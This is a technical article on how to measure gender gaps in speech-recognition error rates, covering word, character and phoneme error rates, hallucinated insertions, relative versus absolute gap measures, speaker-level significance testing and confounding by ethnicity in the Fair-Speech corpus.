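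Herron and colleagues also recommend the speaker average, but their version differs slightly from the formula above. They average the error rates of each speaker's utterances before averaging across speakers, so a speaker's short utterances count as much as the long ones. They report that the builders of the Sonos corpus instead defended scoring individual utterances because it is simpler.

A single speaker can still distort the speaker average, as one man did in Wormald and Harrington's recordings. Herron and colleagues therefore remove speakers whose error rate is more than three standard deviations from the mean. But if a recogniser fails badly on a few women and on no men, that rule can remove the failure the test was meant to find. It is safer to report the average with and without the outliers. Another option is to report the median, which a single extreme speaker barely affects in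 a group of reasonable size. Garnerin and colleagues found median error rates of 29 per cent for women and 25 per cent for men in French broadcasts.

### Counting characters or sounds

WER is calculated from words, which not every language marks clearly. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a test of eleven live dictation systems, counted each Chinese character as one unit because written Mandarin has no spaces. The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula as WER, with characters in place of words. Attanasio and colleagues used CER for Japanese and Yoruba, where spelling varies and word boundaries are ambiguous, and WER for their other 17 languages.

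CER is usually lower than WER because a wrong word often contains mostly the right letters. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* reports an average CER of 5.1 per cent and an average WER of 10.2 per cent on the same transcripts. A gender gap of one percentage point in CER may therefore be as serious as a gap of two points in WER, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

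Studies of pronunciation count errors in phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, such as the "p" and "b" that separate "pat" from "bat". In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two models that write phonetic symbols instead of ordinary spelling. A standard phoneme error rate penalises accents, because it counts a strongly breathed "p" as an error where a plain one is expected, so they added a "soft" version that ignores substitutions between sounds they treat as equivalent. For one of the models, this cut the error rate on Spanish from 33.3 to 10.4 per cent.

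Women and men had similar phoneme error rates in three of the four corpora used to compare genders. In the fourth, one model did significantly worse on women, by 6.7 points, and the other did better on women, but not significantly. Software generated the reference phonemes from ordinary transcripts, so they reflect a standard pronunciation rather than what each speaker said. If a woman's accent differs from that standard, a model that transcribes her sounds exactly will still be scored as making errors.

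### Errors that count the same

In the hand-scored sentence, the lost "not" and the added "a" each raise the WER by 12.5 points, but only the lost "not" reverses the meaning. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives a real medical example in which a recogniser wrote "not throat" as "not so". The transcript's WER was about 12 per cent, but clinicians judged that the error could significantly affect the patient's treatment because the text no longer ruled out a symptom. They saw no clinical impact in another transcript, which had "sitting" in place of "feeling" and a WER of 33 per cent.

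Researchers can score the important words separately. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, reports the share of conversations in which "no fever" becomes "fever" or the reverse. Mansoor and colleagues separately scored names, which made up 183 of the 10,776 words in their English dictations. One system, Deepgram's Nova-3, wrote 81.4 per cent of the name words correctly and 91.1 per cent of the other words. That difference of nearly ten points added only about 0.2 points to its WER, so a gender gap confined to names would barely show in the WER.

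WER also does not show how errors are distributed. Mansoor and colleagues point out that in a dictation of eleven sentences, a WER of 9 per cent could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing.

### Hesitations in the reference transcript

Transcribers must decide whether to keep disfluencies such as filler words, as in a verbatim reference, or leave them out, as in a clean one. Recognisers can also leave them out. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), Whisper transcribed only 2.5 per cent of filler words by default, and 41 per cent when prompted to keep them.

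If the reference transcript and the recogniser follow different conventions, WER counts correct output as errors. Suppose men say five fillers in every 100 words and women say three, and the recogniser leaves them all out. If the reference is verbatim, every filler counts as a deletion, which adds five points to the men's WER and three to the women's. The result is a two-point gap even if the recogniser gets every other word right. If the reference also leaves out fillers, the gap disappears.

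Earlier studies mostly found more filled pauses in men's speech, but *Umm... With Transformers?* (2026), a study of four parliaments, found that men produced 36 per cent fewer than women overall. The whole difference came from the Croatian and Serbian parliaments, with no reliable difference in the Czech and Polish ones. Speakers averaged between one and four filled pauses a minute, so the convention for filled pauses would probably shift a gender gap on this material by no more than a percentage point or two, though many published gaps are about that size. Individuals vary much more than these averages do. The 13 young men whom Wormald and Harrington recorded produced between 31 and 111 disfluencies in five minutes.

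The convention can even change which system looks better. Mansoor and colleagues scored Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe against both the script their speaker meant to read and what the speaker actually said. On dictations from a quiet room, the default setting had a WER of 6.9 per cent against the script, compared with 3.9 per cent for a setting that removes hesitations. Against the actual speech, the default setting did better, at 3.7 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent.

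Deleting fillers from both the reference and the system's output before scoring only partly solves the problem. In an experiment described in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024), removing "uh" and "um", and then phrases such as "you know", lowered the error rate less than scoring every output against both a verbatim and a clean reference. Two references per recording cost more, but in a gender test they ensure that neither group is penalized for hesitating.

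### Text that nobody spoke

Some recognisers add words or whole sentences that are not in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023, and about 1.4 per cent of the transcripts contained invented text. They classed 38 per cent of these as harmful, for example because the invented text described violence or attributed an illness to somebody. When they reran the 187 affected recordings that December, Whisper still invented text for 12 of them.

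In one recording the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got four of the six words right and added a nine-word sentence about mixing softened butter. Two substitutions and nine insertions in six words make a WER of 183 per cent. Those eleven errors would barely change a pooled score over thousands of words. They also count the same as eleven harmless errors, although a reader can often spot a misheard word but has no way of spotting a plausible sentence that the speaker never said.

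After controlling for other traits, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that women's recordings were no more or less likely than men's to trigger invented text. Long stretches without speech and higher word counts made invented text more likely. The study covered one recogniser in 2023, and a gender gap could still arise with other systems or in recordings where one group pauses more.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, used the insertion rate, I / N, to look for this kind of error in nine recognisers. Whisper's large-v3 model inserted 9.62 words for every 100 reference words on Indian-accented English, but fewer than one on American English. Insertions made up half of its errors on the Indian-accented recordings, and its WER there was higher than that of a much smaller Whisper model. About 43 per cent of the insertions were repetitions in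 a loop, 48 per cent were function words such as "the", and 9 per cent changed the meaning. Five recognisers with LLM decoders stayed below 3.1 insertions per 100 words on the same recordings. A single WER does not show these differences, so a tester should report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately for women and men.

WER can't be computed for recordings without speech, because the reference is empty and N is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites work in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of such recordings. Attanasio and colleagues removed silent recordings with an empty reference from their data. This is reasonable for comparing error rates, but their gender gaps therefore leave out any text invented for those recordings.

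### The share of unusable transcripts

An average also says little about how many people get a transcript that is no use to them. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, dealt with this by counting the recordings whose error rate exceeded a threshold t:

Unusable share = (recordings in the group with WER > t) / (all recordings in the group)

Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems of the time on interviews with Black and white Americans, and counted a recording as unusable if its WER was at least 50 per cent. The average WER was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, a ratio of less than two to one. The share of unusable recordings was 23 per cent for Black speakers and 1.6 per cent for white speakers, a ratio of about fourteen to one. The same calculation works for women and men, and it can count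 speakers instead of recordings. Mansoor and colleagues counted speakers in a test of 107 people who read a passage in a whisper. Their own installation of Whisper had an average WER of 11.5 per cent, but 20 of the 107 speakers had a WER of 20 per cent or more.

*The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, an article about transcribing police interviews, cites three sources that can help in choosing the threshold. One found that correcting a transcript with a WER of 30 per cent takes as long as typing one from scratch. Guidance from Microsoft says that a WER of 5 to 10 per cent is ready to use and 20 per cent is acceptable. Another study found that even a character error rate of 3 per cent was intolerable for air traffic control, because many of the errors fell on numbers.

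Whisper's gender gap in Arabic disappeared at a higher threshold, and changing the threshold can also reverse a gap. In the four-speaker example, one of the two women and neither of the men are above a threshold of 20 per cent, but one woman and both men are above 8 per cent. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues avoided relying on a single threshold by plotting the share of recordings above every possible error rate, with one curve for each group. If the women's curve is always above the men's, women do worse at every threshold. If the curves cross, which group does worse depends on how many errors users can tolerate.

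## Measuring the gap and testing whether it is systematic

After measuring separate error rates for women and men, a tester must choose how to express the difference as a number and how to test whether it would recur with other speakers. Both choices can change the finding. On a standard set of English audiobooks, for example, the same transcripts yield a statistically significant gender gap or no significant gap, depending on whether the test treats recordings or readers as its units.

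### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is one group's error rate minus the other's, in percentage points. Attanasio and colleagues instead report a relative gap:

E = 100 × (error_A − error_B) / error_B

In their main comparison A is women and B is men, so a positive value means more errors on women. Ginjala and colleagues use the max/min ratio, the larger error rate divided by the smaller, which is 1 when the groups fare equally. Herron and colleagues describe a fourth measure, common in published studies, that compares each group with everybody in the test:

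relative error = 100 × (error_group − error_all) / error_all

Suppose one recogniser gets 20 per cent of men's words and 22 per cent of women's words wrong, while a better one gets 2 and 4 per cent wrong, respectively. With equal numbers of women and men, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | Men 20%, women 22% | Men 2%, women 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 2 points | 2 points |
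| Relative gap E | 10% | 100% |
| Max/min ratio | 1.1 | 2 |
| Women's relative error against the whole test set | 4.8% | 33.3% |

In a dictated text of 500 words, both recognisers make ten more errors for a woman than for a man. With the weaker one, she corrects 110 errors and he corrects 100, a difference that neither is likely to notice. With the better one, she corrects 20 errors, twice as many as his 10. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge that E does not show the absolute gap. An E of 10 per cent means a gap of 0.2 points if men's error rate is 2 per cent, and 2 points if it is 20 per cent.

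The ratio of women's to men's error rates tends to grow as recognisers improve. Suppose that noise and rare names add c percentage points to everyone's error rate, and that women have a further g points of error. The ratio is then (c + g)/c, or 1 + g/c. Reducing c but not g raises the ratio, although nobody gets a worse transcript. Cutting everyone's errors by the same proportion keeps the ratio the same and shrinks the absolute gap.

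The ratio between men's and women's error rates can grow even as both rates fall, as Ginjala and colleagues' results on Fair-Speech show. Men fared worse with all nine recognisers. With Wav2Vec2-large, a 2020 model that uses no language model, the error rate was 37.9 per cent for men and 27.5 per cent for women. With the larger Qwen3-ASR model, it was 6.8 and 3.1 per cent. The absolute gap fell from 10.4 points to 3.7, while the ratio rose from 1.38 to 2.18. Judged by the ratio alone, the newer model is less fair, yet it gives men far better transcripts. Within the Whisper family, however, the ratio fell along with the error rates, from 1.79 for the small model to 1.33 for large-v3.

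Ratios can also shrink because a recogniser gets worse. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30 per cent of the audio, the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups fell for every model, because everybody's error rate rose steeply. They therefore recommend reporting both the error rate of each group and a relative measure. Printing the two error rates is the simplest safeguard, because readers can calculate the other figures from them.

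### How the point of comparison changes the result

The choice of divisor can distort a relative measure. Attanasio and colleagues always divide by the men's error rate to calculate E. If women's error rate is 4 per cent and men's is 2, E is +100 per cent, but if the figures are reversed it is −50 per cent. Averaging E over one language of each kind gives +25 per cent, which looks like a bias against women even though the two gaps are equal and opposite. Dividing by the error rate of the whole test set distorts the comparison when one gender dominates the corpus. If women make up 90 per cent of the speakers, with an error rate of 4 per cent against men's 2, women's relative error is only +5 per cent and men's is −47 per cent.

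The max/min ratio doesn't show which gender fares worse, and it also exaggerates the gap. *De-biasing "bias" measurement (2022)* shows that many common summary measures of disparity overstate the true differences, especially when there are many groups and some are small. Suppose a recogniser has the same underlying error rate for women and men, and that individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, roughly what Wormald and Harrington's recordings gave. Tests with 20 women and 20 men would show an average difference of about 1.8 points between the larger and the smaller rate. Over many such tests, signed gaps would average zero, but max/min ratios would average above 1, because chance pushes the ratio above 1 whichever group does worse. For the same reason, an interval that lies wholly above 1 is no evidence of a gap if the tester computed it from max/min ratios.

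Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared several measures on the same Dutch transcripts. They used five recognisers: three versions of a network that they trained on about 430 hours of speech from native Dutch adults, and Whisper's small model before and after further training on the same recordings. The test speakers were native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults, who read aloud and talked to a machine. Patel and colleagues computed how far each group's error rate was from that of the group with the lowest error rate and from that of native adults, both in percentage points and as a percentage of the reference group's error rate. They then averaged the gaps over the groups.

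Adding altered copies of the training recordings, some sped up or slowed down, lowered every group's error rate on speech directed at a machine. The table shows the effect on the average gap for this kind of speech.

| Average gap | Plain training | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| From the best-served group, in points | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| From the best-served group, relative | 34% | 71% |
| From native adults, in points | 25.5 | 21.5 |
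| From native adults, relative | 108% | 108% |

On these figures, bias rose, doubled, fell or stayed the same, depending on how it is calculated. Native teenagers, the best-served group, had the largest drop in error rate, at 12 points, so the other groups fell further behind them. The error rate for native adults dropped by only 4 points, so the other groups moved closer to them. The comparison with native adults is also uneven, because their recordings were telephone conversations.

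A poor recogniser can again look fair. Before further training, Whisper's small model had the highest average error rate of the five but the smallest average gap from the best-served group on read speech. When people talked to a machine, its average gap from native adults was only 1.6 points, because it got 54 per cent of the native adults' words wrong.

Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median and standard deviation of error rates as well as the average, and measuring bias as a relative gap from the best-served group. They note that the bias against that group is then zero by definition. Their groups differed in age and native language, not gender. When the groups are women and men, the best-served group can change from one test to the next, so a tester who follows the recommendation has to state each time which group it was.

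### Why recordings are not independent evidence

Any measured gap comes from a sample, so testers usually calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. That calculation often treats every recording as independent, which overstates how much information several recordings of one person contain.

The loss of information follows a simple formula. If each speaker contributes d recordings, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error rate is

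1 + (d − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all recordings were independent. With 30 recordings each and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 12.6, so the uncertainty, which grows with the square root of the variance, is about 3.5 times as large. Three thousand recordings are then worth about 240 independent ones.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured the effect by simulating errors on 3,000 recordings for two recognisers with true error rates of 10 and 9.5 per cent. They computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, which should contain the true value in about 95 per cent of tests. When the recordings were in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.4, intervals that treated recordings as independent contained the true value only 41 per cent of the time. Intervals that accounted for the blocks were 3.5 times as wide, as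 the formula predicts, and contained it 96 per cent of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.05, intervals that ignored the blocks contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time.

When researchers compare two recognisers on the same recordings, the speakers are the same for both systems, so much of the variation between voices cancels out. In a gender test, the women and the men are different people, so this variation does not cancel out.

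### Tests that use speakers as units

The simplest remedy is to compute one error rate per speaker and compare the women's rates with the men's. Three kinds of test are common.

The rank-sum test, which Garnerin and colleagues used, ranks all the speakers from the lowest error rate to the highest, adds up the women's ranks, and calculates how often random gender labels would give a total at least as extreme. One speaker with a very high error rate has little influence, because only the rank counts. With few speakers, the test can detect only very consistent differences. For example, eight ranks can be divided between four women and four men in 70 ways, and only two of them separate the genders completely, so the smallest possible probability is 2 in 70, or 2.9 per cent. A gap in a group this small is significant at the 5 per cent level only if every woman does worse than every man, or the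 reverse, and it can never reach the 1 per cent level that Garnerin and colleagues required.

The t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, which is

√(s_w²/n_w + s_m²/n_m)

where s is the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates and n the number of speakers in each group. Herron and colleagues ran t-tests on speakers' averages. Unlike a rank test, the t-test takes the size of the differences into account, so a single outlier can decide the result.

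The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original one. To bootstrap by speaker, a tester draws women at random from the women in the test, putting each back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The tester does the same with the men, computes the gap and repeats the procedure, usually 1,000 times. The tester then sorts the 1,000 gaps and takes the 25th and 975th as the ends of a 95 per cent interval. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues, who transcribed the Casual Conversations dataset, calculated their intervals this way from 1,000 bootstrap samples. The method works for any signed measure of the gap and doesn't assume that error rates follow a bell curve.

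### Regression with a term for each speaker

Averaging by speaker throws away some information, such as the length of each recording and what the person said. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, keep every recording and add a term for the speaker. In their model, the number of errors in recording j of speaker i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an expected value of λ_ij:

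log λ_ij = log N_ij + μ_gender(i) + r_i + θ·x_ij

N_ij is the number of words in the reference. The term μ is the effect of gender, and e raised to the men's μ minus the women's μ is the ratio of the men's error rate to the women's. The term r_i is the tendency of speaker i to get more or fewer errors than others of the same gender. The model treats r_i as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width from the data. The vector x_ij holds other traits of the speaker or the recording, such as age, and θ holds their effects.

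They tested the model on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate of 5 per cent. Each group had 5,000 ten-word recordings from 100 speakers. A typical speaker's error rate was either 50 per cent above the average or a third below it. Bootstrapping the recordings as if they were independent produced a "significant" gap in 42.6 per cent of the tests. With 500 speakers and the same number of recordings, it produced one in 14.9 per cent. The model with a speaker term found a significant gap in about 5 per cent, as expected when there is no true gap.

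The x term accounts for confounders that the tester has recorded. In another simulation, a trait that raised errors by about 11 per cent was present in 90 per cent of one group's recordings and 10 per cent of the other's. Comparing the plain error rates gave a false gap in 83 per cent of the tests, and including the trait in the model reduced this to 5 per cent.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, extended the method to recognisers built on LLMs. The new version models inserted words separately from deleted and substituted ones, because insertions have no upper limit while the other two can't exceed the number of reference words. It also controls for what each sentence is about. Liu fed the reference text to the recogniser's own LLM, condensed the LLM's internal representation into eight numbers, and put them into the regression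 as x. The regression then compares women and men whose sentences the LLM represents in similar ways.

Both studies tried their methods on the two LibriSpeech test sets, "clean" with 40 readers and "other" with 33. The 2021 study trained its own recogniser, while Liu used Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. The table gives men's error rate divided by women's, with 95 per cent intervals. A ratio below 1 means the error rate was lower for men, and the gap is significant if the interval excludes 1.

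| Test set and study | Recordings as units | With a speaker term | With speaker and content terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Liu and colleagues | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |
| Clean, Liu | 0.72 (0.66–0.79) | 0.78 (0.60–1.01) | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) |
| Other, Liu and colleagues | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |
| Other, Liu | 1.16 (1.09–1.24) | 1.13 (0.88–1.45) | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |

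When recordings are the units of analysis, all four gaps are significant, but men do better on one test set and worse on the other. When the analysis includes a speaker term, none of the gaps is significant. Two very different recognisers, in studies five years apart, show the same reversal, which suggests that it comes more from the particular readers and texts in each set than from either recogniser.

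Liu concludes that speaker characteristics and differences between sentences, rather than gender itself, largely explain the gaps. That is reasonable for the "other" set, where the estimate moved from 1.16 almost to 1. It goes too far for the "clean" set, where the best estimate is still that men get 20 per cent fewer errors than women. That gap lost significance mostly because the interval widened. The interval now runs from 38 per cent fewer errors for men to 4 per cent more, so forty readers are too few to tell a large gap from none.

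Controlling for content also measures something narrower than users may want to know. Audiobook readers didn't write the text, so differences in wording between them depend on which texts the corpus happens to include. In conversation, people choose their own words, and a model that controls for content doesn't show any gap those choices cause, nor does a test on identical text.

Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the error count equals its mean. Real error counts vary more than that, because a recogniser that gets stuck repeating a phrase can insert dozens of words at once. The speaker term also uses the same bell curve for both genders, so if women's error rates vary more than men's, the model will misestimate the difference between their averages.

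Public rankings now use this method. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) applies a mixed-effects Poisson regression, a Poisson model with speaker-type terms like those above, to 2,648 recordings from Fair-Speech. According to Lin and colleagues, the resulting score combines the WER with a penalty for unfairness. A single score is convenient for ranking, but a low overall error rate can offset a recogniser's gender gap, and a reader who sees only the score won't know the gap exists.

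### A thousand resamples and a t-test

Attanasio and colleagues tested their gaps differently in their study of 19 languages. For each comparison, they took 40 per cent of the recordings from the smaller gender group and the same number from the larger one, and measured each group's error rate. They did this 1,000 times, averaged each gender's results, and ran a t-test on the difference between the averages.

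As they describe it, this procedure does manufacture significance. A t-test asks how precisely the data pin down an average, and the precision depends on how many observations there are. Here the observations are resamples, which a computer can produce without limit from the same recordings. If a group's error rate varies between resamples with a standard deviation of s, then with R resamples

t = difference / (s√(2/R))

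so t grows with the square root of R, whatever the recordings contain.

If s is 2 points for both genders and the average difference is 0.3 points, 100 resamples give a t of 1.06, which is not significant. With 1,000 resamples of the same recordings, t rises to 3.35, and the probability of a value that large arising by chance is below 1 in 1,000. Yet women would do worse than men in only about 54 per cent of those 1,000 resamples, and an interval from the 25th to the 975th difference would extend well to either side of zero. With 1,000 resamples, any difference larger than about 9 per cent of s passes the test.

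The sampling also understates the uncertainty in another way. Attanasio and colleagues kept each speaker's share constant to stop talkative speakers from dominating. Every resample therefore contains much the same people, and the results vary only with the choice of their recordings. Even a percentile interval from these samples would describe how the recogniser performs on these speakers, not on others.

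The gaps are still usable as estimates, but the label "p < 0.05" adds almost nothing to them. The reliability of each gap depends on the number of speakers, which varies widely. Common Voice had 476 women and 2,262 men in English, but only 11 women and 39 men in Serbian. Attanasio and colleagues estimated, by grouping similar voices, that Fleurs had four women and four men in German, and they list the small number of Fleurs speakers among their limitations.

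### Testing many languages and recognisers at once

When there is no gap, a sound test at the 5 per cent level still gives a significant result about once in 20 tries. Attanasio and colleagues compared women and men in 19 languages on each of two corpora and in 11 languages on a third, using two recognisers, for 98 comparisons in all. If there were no gaps and the tests were independent, about five comparisons would still be significant, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99 per cent. Attanasio and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons.

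The Bonferroni correction, the strictest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 98 tests, a gap would need a probability below about 1 in 2,000. This keeps false alarms rare but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is milder. The tester sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the kth with 0.05 × k/m, and finds the largest k that passes. That gap and all those before it count as significant. On average, no more than 5 per cent of these gaps will be false. Neither correction can fix probabilities from a t-test over resamples, because those are far too small to begin with.

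Repeated tests on the same speakers are also weaker evidence of a general gap than tests on different speakers. All nine recognisers tested by Ginjala and colleagues did worse on men in Fair-Speech. That is strong evidence about the 593 people in the corpus, but it is not nine separate confirmations that recognisers do worse on men. If the men in Fair-Speech are harder to recognise for some reason other than gender, that reason will affect all nine results.

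### How far a systematic gap has to extend

A significant gap in a single test is only initial evidence of bias, because "systematic" can mean that the gap persists across several kinds of change.

Every claim of bias needs evidence that the gap holds across speakers, because otherwise a few individuals may account for it. This requires a test that treats speakers as the units and includes enough of them, according to the sample-size formula, to detect a gap of the size in question.

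Retraining is needed only for claims about a way of building recognisers. Outsiders can't retrain commercial products, and few can afford to retrain large open models.

The gender gap reverses between LibriSpeech's two test sets, which shows how easily a gap found in one set of recordings can fail to appear in another. Ginjala and colleagues found almost no gap on Common Voice, with no ratio above 1.12, but ratios of up to 2.42 on Fair-Speech. The two corpora may differ in which women and men they recorded, which is a more plausible explanation than the one Ginjala and colleagues suggest. They attribute the larger gap to everybody in Fair-Speech reading the same sentences, which would reveal differences between voices, but the participants chose their own words in response to prompts.

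A gap in read speech may vanish or reverse in conversation, and background noise can also change it. In stress tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the recogniser with the most even results across English accents had a max/min ratio between accents of 1.82 on clean audio and 2.96 with moderate noise. Attanasio and colleagues found smaller gender gaps in parliamentary speeches than in read sentences, although they had expected more variation in spontaneous speech.

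To find out whether one captioning service is biased, researchers need to test only that service. A claim that speech recognition as a technology favours a gender requires evidence of the gap in many independently built systems.

The table shows how far five studies went. The speaker numbers are for one gender in one test set, except where noted.

| Study | Speakers | Retrained to check | Corpora | Kinds of speech | Recognisers |
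|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnerin and colleagues, 2021 | 40 readers in all | Yes | 1 | Audiobooks | 1 design |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 to 54 | No | 2 | Audiobooks, voice commands | 1 design |
| Attanasio and colleagues | 4 to 2,262 | No | 3 | Read sentences, parliamentary speeches | 2 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 272 men, 321 women in Fair-Speech | No | 2 | Read sentences, prompted commands | 9 |
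| Liu | 16 to 20 | No | 1 | Audiobooks | 1 |

Recent studies mostly extend their tests to more corpora and more recognisers, which takes little more than computing time. They rarely retrain the recognisers, and many have too few speakers to detect the gaps they look for. Adding recognisers can't make up for that, because each one is tested on the same voices.

Researchers have not agreed on how many corpora a gap must appear in, whether it must always favour the same gender, or how large it must be to matter. Herron and colleagues describe a recogniser as fair to a group if its relative error is "statistically negligible", but a biased recogniser could meet that standard if the test has too few speakers to detect the gap. To show that there is no bias, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be harmless, say one point, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies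 within that limit. None of the LibriSpeech intervals with a speaker term comes close to this. The narrowest, from Liu's analysis of the "clean" set, is compatible both with men getting 40 per cent fewer errors than women and with no gap.

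## Separating gender from ethnicity, dialect and other differences

A gap that holds across thousands of speakers may still have nothing to do with gender. Suppose a recogniser gets 10 per cent of words wrong in dialect X and 4 per cent in dialect Y, whoever is speaking. In the test corpus, 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women speak X, and everybody contributes the same number of words. The error rates are then:

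- men: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 per cent
- women: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 per cent

The men's error rate is almost 50% higher than the women's, yet the system transcribes men and women with the same dialect equally well. Adding more speakers would not help, because a larger corpus makes this gap more statistically significant.

Such a gap equals the difference between the two groups' shares of X speakers, multiplied by the difference between the two dialects' error rates. Here that is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. A trait can therefore confound a gender comparison only if it is more common in one gender and also changes the error rate.

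Confounding can also hide or reverse a gap. If the same recogniser's error rate were one percentage point higher for women than for men in both dialects, the overall rates would be 6.2 per cent for women and 7.6 per cent for men. The recogniser would appear to serve women better, although it served them worse in each dialect. If the difference within each dialect were 2.4 points, the overall rates would be identical.

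### Comparing matched subgroups

The remedy is to compare men with women who are similar in other respects, which Herron and colleagues recommend under the name conditional statistical parity. Ordinary statistical parity requires equal error rates for women and men overall, while the conditional version requires equal rates when other attributes, such as ethnicity, background noise or the difficulty of the text, are held fixed. In the example, a tester would compare men and women who speak X, do the same for Y, and average the two gaps, weighting X and Y the same way for both genders.

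Matching makes the estimate of the gender gap less precise. If the corpus has 100 men and 100 women, and individual error rates have a standard deviation of σ, the overall gap has a standard error of about 0.14σ. Only 60 men and 20 women speak X, so the standard error of the gap among them is 0.26σ, and the gap has to be nearly twice as large for the test to detect it. A tester who assumes that the gap is the same in both dialects can combine the two estimates, which lowers the standard error to 0.155σ. The loss of precision is therefore large mainly when a tester wants a separate result for each subgroup, or divides the speakers so finely that many men have no woman to match. In Fair-Speech, matching on age, ethnicity and the corpus's three income bands divides 593 speakers into 168 subgroups, an average of three to four people each, even without matching on first language.

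Whether to adjust for a trait depends on why it differs between women and men. If a corpus happens to include more Black men than Black women, a tester should adjust for the imbalance because it is an accident of recruitment. Dialect is a harder case because the difference may not be accidental. Veliche and colleagues, who built Fair-Speech, cite sociolinguistic work reporting that women tend to speak in a more standard way than men. If so, some of the extra errors on men come from how men commonly speak, and comparing speakers with equally strong dialects leaves out a disadvantage that male users have. To find out which gender gets worse service, a tester should use an unadjusted comparison on speakers who resemble the users. Adjusting for dialect is then useful for finding out whether dialect is the reason.

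### The Fair-Speech dispute

Every published test on Fair-Speech, a dataset with 56 hours of speech, has found more errors on men than on women. Veliche and colleagues tested four recognisers on it. The gap was smallest with a Meta model trained on social media videos, which had an error rate of 5.75 per cent for men and 3.82 per cent for women. It was largest with Whisper small, at 13.3 per cent for men and 5.16 per cent for women. Whisper large-v2 had about twice the error rate on men, 7.91 per cent against 3.86 per cent.

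They also noticed that many more of the recordings of Black speakers came from men than from women, while the reverse was true for Asian speakers, and they said they would run an analysis that accounted for confounders. However, the regression they describe has a term for each speaker and a term for gender, but none for ethnicity. It gives a ratio of 1.39 between men's and women's error rates, with an interval from 1.26 to 1.53. This is good evidence that the gap is not caused by a few unusual speakers, but it does not separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity.

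In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues reported that all nine recognisers they tested had higher error rates for men than for women on Fair-Speech. The gap was 3.7 percentage points for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate of the nine, and 2.2 points for Whisper large-v3. On Common Voice, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 8.0 per cent for both women and men, and Whisper large-v3 had 11.1 per cent for both. The other seven did slightly worse on women, by at most 2.4 points. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to Fair-Speech's speakers all reading the same sentences.

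Participants in Fair-Speech chose their own words, as Herron and colleagues recognise, and Meta describes the commands as "unscripted". The dataset therefore can't separate the effects of voice from those of wording.

A weaker version of the explanation might hold, since commands about music and phone calls probably vary less than sentences from Common Voice, but it would still not account for the results. Sentences of uneven difficulty add scatter to both genders' error rates, and extra errors shared by everyone shrink the ratio between the rates. Neither effect should make an absolute gap of 3.7 points disappear over some 16,000 recordings. The remaining explanation is a difference between the people in the two corpora.

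Ethnicity is the obvious possible explanation for the gender differences in error rates. In Fair-Speech, native English speakers had the highest error rates with most recognisers, which Ginjala and colleagues attribute to the native speakers being disproportionately Black and Native American. They don't apply the same reasoning to gender, although Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers.

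The formula from the dialect example gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap the ethnic mix could produce. If three-quarters of the Black speakers' recordings came from men, Black speakers would supply about 49 per cent of the men's recordings and 14 per cent of the women's. If all of them came from men, the shares would be 65 per cent and zero, but the corpus doesn't reach that extreme. The table gives the gap in each case, assuming that the recogniser had the same error rate for women and men of the same ethnicity, and that non-Black men and women had the same average error rate. It uses numbers of recordings in place of numbers of words.

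| Recogniser | Published by | Observed gap (points) | Expected if three-quarters were men's | Expected if all were men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta video model, larger | Veliche and colleagues | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Veliche and colleagues | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Ginjala and colleagues | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Ginjala and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
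| Wav2Vec2-large | Ginjala and colleagues | 10.4 | 4.7 | 8.8 |

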